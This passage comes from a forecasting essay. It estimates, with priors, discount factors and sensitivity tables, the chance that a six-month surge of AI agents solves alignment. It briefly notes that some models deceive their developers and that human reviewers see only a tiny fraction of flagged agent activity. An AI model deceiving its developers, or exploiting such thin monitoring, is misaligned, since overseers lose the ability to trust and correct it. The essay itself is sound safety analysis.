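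The Erdős problems also came with exact statements. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the statements of crucial lemmas (intermediate results in a proof) than to prove them. People still disagree about how to state the alignment problem precisely, and an AI that could prove any well-stated conjecture might help very little until someone supplied a precise statement.

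OpenAI also had roughly 4,000 problems to choose from, and its 372 groups of results cover about 9% of them if each group corresponds to one problem. A company can get publicity by solving the 9% that suit its model and saying little about the rest. Alignment is a single problem, and it could easily be among the other 91%. The Erdős set reduces this selection effect because the list was fixed in advance, but 51 of its 68 problems remained unsolved at the end of October.

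Some mathematical successes also depended on methods that people had already developed. The Yang–Mills proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s, and for this part of the problem, more labor of a known kind was enough. Edward Witten, a physicist and mathematician who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's approach, only great complexity. He believes "ten Balabans" would have finished the job by the 1990s.

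The other part of the Yang–Mills problem requires proving that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no similar foundation for it and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". A surge of AI labor could finish what people have started on alignment if alignment resembles the part that AI solved, but there may be nothing to finish if it resembles the other part. The quick successes in mathematics are a reason to take a new tally for AI seriously, but they don't justify starting that tally with a first-trial probability as high as the one for mathematical problems.

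### A target that moves during the surge

A mathematical conjecture stays the same however long people take to prove it, but the systems that alignment researchers want to make safe will probably become more capable during a surge in AI research labor. A method that works in the first month may therefore fail on a model that arrives in the sixth.

At the recent pace of progress, AI systems at the end of a six-month surge could be very different from those at the start. In early September 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of its agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable code in 11 days. On November 9, its researchers said the same work now took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. This measures only one skill, and part of the gain may come from better ways of coordinating agents.

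People and agents together would add about 2,040 effective researcher-years during the surge, raising cumulative effort by 20%. If more capable systems raise the total work that alignment needs by 10% over the same period, about half of that gain is lost. If they raise it by 20%, the field ends the surge no closer to a solution than it began, despite doing more research in six months than in any earlier year. Nobody has measured how the work needed grows with capability, so these rates only illustrate the danger.

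How much the alignment problem changes as AI advances depends partly on the goal. If the goal is to align one particular system slightly more capable than people, and that system can then safely help align its successors, later progress doesn't change the original task. A laboratory could also stop training more capable models while the agents work. If it keeps training them, the methods have to work on systems that don't exist when the research starts.

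New systems also give researchers more to study. Researchers can now experiment on models that sometimes deceive their developers, whereas early alignment theorists could only imagine such deception. More capable models may show other behavior that nobody could study before. If these models doubled each researcher-year's chance of producing a solution, the 1,090 effective researcher-years would count as 2,180, and the surge's chance in a single weighted tally would rise from 5% to about 10%.

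The two effects could cancel out, or either could dominate. In a period of only six months, timing favors the pessimistic effect, because a model that becomes available in the fifth month immediately raises the standard a solution has to meet, but there are only a few weeks left to study it.

The agents may also improve. Suppose the models available for the first four months of a six-month project are not good enough to find the missing ideas, but a better one arrives at the start of the fifth. Two thirds of the agent-hours then add almost no trials, and the remaining third could be worth far more per hour than the average. A laboratory that wanted to use its records for a forecast would have to log agent-hours separately for each model, because a combined total would make the early failures look like evidence against the later attempts.

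### When no amount of the same work is enough

A long effort can have no chance of success, as Problem 1 in the Erdős set shows. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured around 1931 that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ, so the conjecture is false and no amount of work could have proved it. People had also done some work on finding a counterexample, which did have a chance of succeeding.

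Alignment researchers could be making a similar mistake. They might be looking for a guarantee that can't exist, or using methods that can never work on systems more capable than people. In either case, alignment might still be possible through a different kind of research.

P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook stated it in 1971, and most experts think the answer is no. Claude Opus roughly estimates that work on it so far has taken 3,000 to 6,000 person-years, which is similar to the totals for alignment. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI's October 6 release did not solve P versus NP or any other Millennium Prize problem that was still open. On October 26 OpenAI announced a disproof of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that conjecture makes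 a stronger claim than that P and NP differ, so disproving it would leave P versus NP open.

Mathematicians have proved that some approaches to P versus NP can't work. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving computers instant answers to certain questions. They showed that P equals NP with some sets of answers but not with others. An argument that works no matter which answers the computers receive therefore can't settle the original problem. A million researcher-years spent only on such arguments would have no chance of success. The result was still useful because researchers could stop trying them.

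Alignment has no agreed theorem of this kind, so a forecaster has to assign a probability to the possibility that the present kind of work has a success rate of exactly zero. The basic model gives this possibility no weight, which is not how people usually reason about long runs of identical results. Someone who sees a coin land heads 50 times will suspect that it has heads on both sides before concluding that it has a small chance of landing tails.

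If z is the initial probability of a zero success rate, and S is the chance of success by now if the rate is above zero, then after the failures so far the probability of a zero rate is

z / (z + (1 − z)(1 − S)).

The table uses three values for the probability that alignment is impossible: the 10% that Davidson gave for AGI being impossible, the 20% from his low-end estimate, and a more pessimistic value. As before, S is 50%, and the single weighted tally is 1,090 effective researcher-years.

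| Initial weight on a zero rate | Weight after the failures so far | Chance during the surge | Highest possible chance with unlimited further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 4% | 82% |
| 20% | 33% | 3% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 2% | 33% |

For a surge of this size, the discounts matter more than whether the initial weight is 10% or 20%. The weight becomes more important for anyone who plans to continue the same research for many years or multiply the number of agents, because no amount of labor can raise the chance above the limit in the last column.

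A failed surge would be weak evidence that the success rate is zero. A forecaster who initially gave a zero rate 10% weight would give it 18% before the surge and 19% after, because 1,090 more failed researcher-years are unsurprising whether or not the rate is zero. After another 100,000 failed researcher-years, the weight would be 57%. Agents could provide better evidence by trying to prove that certain approaches to alignment can't work, as Baker, Gill and Solovay did for certain approaches to P versus NP. Such a proof would count as a failure in the tally, even though it could save thousands of researcher-years of hopeless work.

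## A worked estimate for a six-month surge

The running example assumes 10,000 researcher-years of past human effort and 30,000 agents working on alignment for six months, or 15,000 nominal researcher-years. Anthropic ran about as many agents in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, but those agents did all kinds of research and engineering, not just alignment.

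The example multiplies the nominal labor by 0.5 for quality, 0.4 for verification and 0.5 for duplication to get effective researcher-years. Each factor is the share of labor left after a discount, so a verification factor of 0.4 means a 60% discount. These values are assumptions, since nobody has measured any of them for alignment research. Together they leave 10% of the nominal labor, slightly more than the 7% (1,090 researcher-years) left by the separate estimates for measurable and conceptual work in the earlier sections.

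### From 15,000 researcher-years to 1,500

The table applies the factors one at a time. As before, it uses the first-trial probabilities of a forecaster who in 2001 would have given alignment a 50% chance of being solved by now.

| Step | Factor | Researcher-years left | Chance, if a trial is a researcher-year | Trials of 1% | Chance, if a trial is a 1% increase | Chance, if a trial is a calendar year |
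|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal labor | – | 15,000 | 43% | 92 | 4.7% | 1% |
| Quality | 0.5 | 7,500 | 27% | 56 | 2.9% | 1% |
| Verification | 0.4 | 3,000 | 13% | 26 | 1.4% | 1% |
| Duplication | 0.5 | 1,500 | 7% | 14 | 0.75% | 1% |

In the last row, the researcher-year chance is 1,500/(10,000 + 10,000 + 1,500), where one 10,000 comes from the prior and the other from the failures so far. The chance for 1% increases is 14/(926 + 926 + 14). The calendar-year chance is 0.5/(25 + 25 + 0.5), and no discount changes it because the surge lasts six months however much the agents achieve.

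These figures leave out the work people do during the same six months. The field's estimated 1,900 people would supply another 950 researcher-years. Without the agents, they would have a 4.5% chance of solving alignment if we count effort in researcher-years, and 0.5% if we count it in 1% increases. Adding the agents raises those chances to 11% and 1.2%. The calendar-year figure is 1% with or without the agents, because it covers everything that happens in those months. Averaged over the three definitions, the agents raise the field's chance from 2.0% to 4.4%.

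### Will the remaining steps fit into six months?

Both counts of labor give a researcher-year the same value whether the field uses it this month or in ten years. Davidson acknowledges that his 1% definition leaves out the benefits of spreading research over time. A simple correction is to multiply the chance by the probability that the remaining steps would fit into six months, given enough labor.

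If that probability is 50%, the researcher-year chance falls from 7% to 3.5% and the chance for 1% increases falls from 0.75% to 0.4%. The calendar-year chance stays the same because it already accounts for time. The average of the three falls from 2.9% to 1.6%. Neither labor-based chance can exceed 50%, however many agents there are.

The 50% is also an assumption. The field's 1,900 people would take about nine and a half months to supply 1,500 researcher-years, so by this measure the surge doesn't compress research much. But someone who expects alignment to need a chain of ideas that takes decades, as Soares does, would choose a probability close to zero.

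Faster agents make a good fit more likely, though by less than their speed suggests. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers did their own work about five times as fast. An estimate by Anthropic implies that they would have to work about 40 times as fast. If the fivefold guess is right and applies to alignment, agents working at five times human speed would make a year of ordinary progress in the six months. The calendar-year chance would then be 2% instead of 1%.

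Davidson handles evidence that success can't come soon differently. He treats the near future as time that has already passed without success, and calculates the odds for the time that remains. When he assumed that nobody would build AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. Someone who is sure that the agents can't solve alignment in their first three months could likewise count those months as failures, which leaves a 1.4% chance for the other three, again averaged over the three definitions. A forecaster who does this because the work takes time shouldn't also multiply by 50% for the same reason.

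### Weighting the definitions of a trial

Even after the discounts, the highest of the three chances is about nine times the lowest, so the combined estimate depends on how much weight each definition gets. Davidson gives each one an initial weight according to how plausible it seemed before any research had failed. He then updates the weights on the failures so far. If w is the initial weight of a definition and S is the probability it gave to the failures that followed, its new weight is

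wS / (the sum of wS over all definitions).

With one virtual success, S is (1/f − 1)/(1/f − 1 + n), where f is the first-trial probability and n is the number of failed trials.

Davidson uses the example of a red button to explain the reason for updating. A coin toss determines whether the button has an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound each time it is pressed. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the probability that the button is the 80% kind falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

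Keeping the weights fixed leads to contradictions. Suppose Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that a button is broken and always silent, and a 50% chance that it makes a sound half the time. He must then give at least a 50% chance to three silent presses in a row. But if he never changes his weights, he will give each press a 75% chance of silence, so three in a row will get only 0.75³, or about 42%.

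If every definition implied a 50% chance of solving alignment by now, the failure so far was equally likely under all of them, so the update leaves their equal weights unchanged. The average chance that the surge succeeds is about 16% before the discounts and 3% after them.

The update matters when the priors differ. Suppose the researcher-year prior had given even odds of success within the first 1,000 researcher-years, rather than the first 10,000. The discounted surge's chance of success under that prior would rise from 7% to 12%. But 10,000 failures in a row would have had only a 9% chance under the same prior, so its weight would drop from 33% to 8%, and the weighted average would fall from 2.9% to 1.8%. With fixed weights, the average would have risen to 4.6%. A forecaster who was too optimistic about labor in 2001 should therefore give less weight to counting by researcher-years.

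Davidson suggests giving less weight to a definition that depends on speculative reasoning and more to one that uses more information about research inputs. Calendar years deserve extra weight if the forecaster already expected rapid growth when choosing the first-trial probability. For AGI, he gave equal weight to calendar years, 1% increases in researcher-years, and 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. The last of these measures progress in AI capabilities and provides little information about alignment.

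The equal weights above replace it with single researcher-years, which favors the surge. Davidson gave that definition no weight because he considers it unreasonable, but it accounts for about 80% of the 3% estimate. The table shows how the average depends on the weights.

| Weight on researcher-years | Weight on 1% increases | Weight on calendar years | Chance before discounts | Chance after discounts |
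|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 16% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 1.4% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.9% |

The most defensible weights seem to be 10% on single researcher-years, 60% on 1% increases and 30% on calendar years. Single researcher-years deserve some weight because alignment may turn out to be a long list of known tasks. The 1% increases deserve the most because nobody knows within a factor of ten how much work remains. Calendar years deserve substantial weight because some of the work may have to happen in order.

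A forecaster can include the possibility that alignment has no solution as one more entry in the average. If that possibility starts with a probability of 10% and the other three entries share the rest equally, its probability rises to 18% after the failures so far, and the estimate falls from 2.9% to 2.4%.

The outcome of the surge would change the weights again. If the surge failed, someone who had believed the undiscounted figure of 15,000 researcher-years would lower the weight on the researcher-year definition from 33% to 23%. If the discounts are right, the surge would have added only 1,500 effective researcher-years, and its failure would lower the weight to 32%.

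### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the discounted estimate of 2.9%, which uses equal weights and does not correct for serial time. The inputs are ordered by how many percentage points they move the result. Weights are updated on past failure wherever the priors differ.

| Input | Values tried | Chance of solving alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal agent labor | 1,800 to 66,000 researcher-years | 0.7% to 9.5% |
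| Weights on the definitions | All on 1% increases, or all on researcher-years | 0.8% to 7.0% |
| Past human effort | 27,000 to 3,600 researcher-years | 1.3% to 6.8% |
| Verification factor | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.0% to 5.7% |
| Quality factor | 0.1 to 1 | 0.9% to 5.1% |
| Duplication factor | 0.15 to 0.7 | 1.1% to 3.8% |
| Chance that the remaining steps fit | 10% to 100% | 0.6% to 2.9% |
| Effort at which the labor-based priors gave even odds | 100,000, 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years | 1.1%, 1.9% or 2.9% |
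| Initial weight on alignment being impossible | 20% to none | 1.9% to 2.9% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 2.2% to 2.9% |

The ranking depends on the ranges, which are judgments. The ranges for the three factors are wide because one number has to cover both measurable and conceptual research.

Nominal labor comes first because of its high figure, 66,000 researcher-years. That figure counts every hour of 30,000 agents running day and night as an hour of human work, before the discounts. The low figure, 1,800 researcher-years, assumes that a company puts only 12% of those agents on alignment, which is about the share of computing power that Anthropic's AI-led research gave to safety in July, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in its research organization. At that rate, agents working for the 1,900 people in alignment would add about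 2,900 nominal researcher-years in six months, and the estimate would be 0.9%.

The high figure also assumes that the verification factor stays at 0.4, although more output means more to check. Anthropic's safety monitoring gives an idea of how little of the output from 30,000 agents people can examine, though it looks for dangerous behavior rather than bad research. Mint reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them. If the number of agents doubled and the verification factor fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the surge would still supply only 1,500 effective researcher-years.

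The estimate of past effort has a large effect partly because changing it also changes the prior. A forecaster who assumes even odds of success by now must expect alignment to be easier if past effort totals 3,600 researcher-years than if it totals 27,000. Under that assumption, the researcher-year chance ranges from 2.7% to 17%. If the prior gives even odds at 10,000 researcher-years whatever the true total, the range narrows to 3.9% to 10%.

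Setting the labor-based priors at even odds of success by now is close to the most favorable choice for the surge. The estimate would be lower if they put success either much later or much earlier. With a much later date, they would give little chance of success in the next 1,500 researcher-years, and with a much earlier one, the failures so far would count heavily against them.

The calculation multiplies the three factors, so halving any one of them halves the effective labor. The estimate is 0.4% with all three at the low end of their ranges and 12% with all three at the high end. Errors in the factors could easily go in the same direction, since a more capable model would probably do better research and also help people check it. The combined uncertainty about the discounts is therefore larger than the uncertainty about any other input in the table.

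### Counting the same loss twice

Multiplying discounts is valid only if each one accounts for a different loss. Shared blind spots are easy to count twice. A forecaster might lower the duplication factor because thousands of copies of one model all lack the same idea, then lower the verification factor because AI reviewers running on that model lack it too. But if no agent ever proposes the right answer, the reviewers' inability to recognize it causes no further loss.

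Suppose this blind spot wastes 20% of the labor and the forecaster has included it in both factors. Removing it from the verification factor raises that factor from 0.4 to 0.5, which raises the effective labor from 1,500 to 1,875 researcher-years and the estimate from 2.9% to 3.5%. A sensible rule is that the duplication factor covers ideas that agents never have, and the verification factor covers wrong results that people accept.

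The quality factor can discount failed tasks twice, depending on how the forecaster counted nominal labor. If the 15,000 researcher-years are the sum of the time humans would need for the tasks that agents completed, the count already excludes failed tasks, and the quality discount should cover only weaknesses in the completed work. A forecaster who starts from agent-hours has to subtract the failures as well.

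A similar mistake is to discount AI labor for faults that the 10,000 researcher-years of human labor also has, such as repeated work and unread papers. The discount should cover only the extra share that the agents lose. If the agents keep 50% of their labor after duplication and people keep 75%, the right factor is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. The surge then supplies 2,000 effective researcher-years, and the estimate rises to 3.7%. If people lose as much to duplication as the agents do, there should be no duplication discount.

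Computing power can cause the same problem. Davidson suggests that future work could define a trial by labor and computing power together, as a 1% increase in

L^α C^(1−α),

where L is labor, C is computing power and α sets their relative importance. Under this definition, a surge that adds many agents but few processors contains fewer trials. The duplication range used here already allows for a shortage of processors, so a forecaster who adopted the joint definition would have to raise the duplication factor to avoid subtracting that loss again.
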